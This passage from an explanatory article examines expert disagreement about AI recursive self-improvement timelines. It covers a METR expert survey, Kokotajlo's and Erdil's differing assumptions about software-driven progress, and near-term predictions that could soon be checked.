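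There were 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed any of these medians. On several questions, their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR says the experts were not representative of the field. Its later finding about Anthropic doesn't settle the main question either, because it concerns one company, uses a different measure and implies a doubling rather than a tripling.

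### Where fast and slow forecasters part

Erdil traces most of the disagreement to Kokotajlo's assumption that AI could improve its own software by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. This is the same dispute about experimental compute, which past data don't settle.

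Forecasters also disagree about what automated research would fix. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn, to disappear soon after AI takes over the research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with his critics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He thinks they can still automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then develop the missing abilities. But if good research requires those abilities, models will need them before they can automate it.

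Some of the disagreement is only about what "self-improvement" means. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that a kind of self-improvement has been going on for years, while Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, fears a fully autonomous version. They could seem to disagree about whether self-improvement has begun even if they agreed on every fact about today's AI companies.

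Expert judgement is most useful where people have relevant knowledge that they can't publish or easily quantify. METR's team saw Anthropic's internal records, so its opinion about the cause of the acceleration draws on information that outsiders lack. Most of the forecasters who changed their minds afterwards did not see those records, so their forecasts show what METR's report would imply under various assumptions but don't independently confirm it.

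Some of these forecasts will soon be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam that year, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
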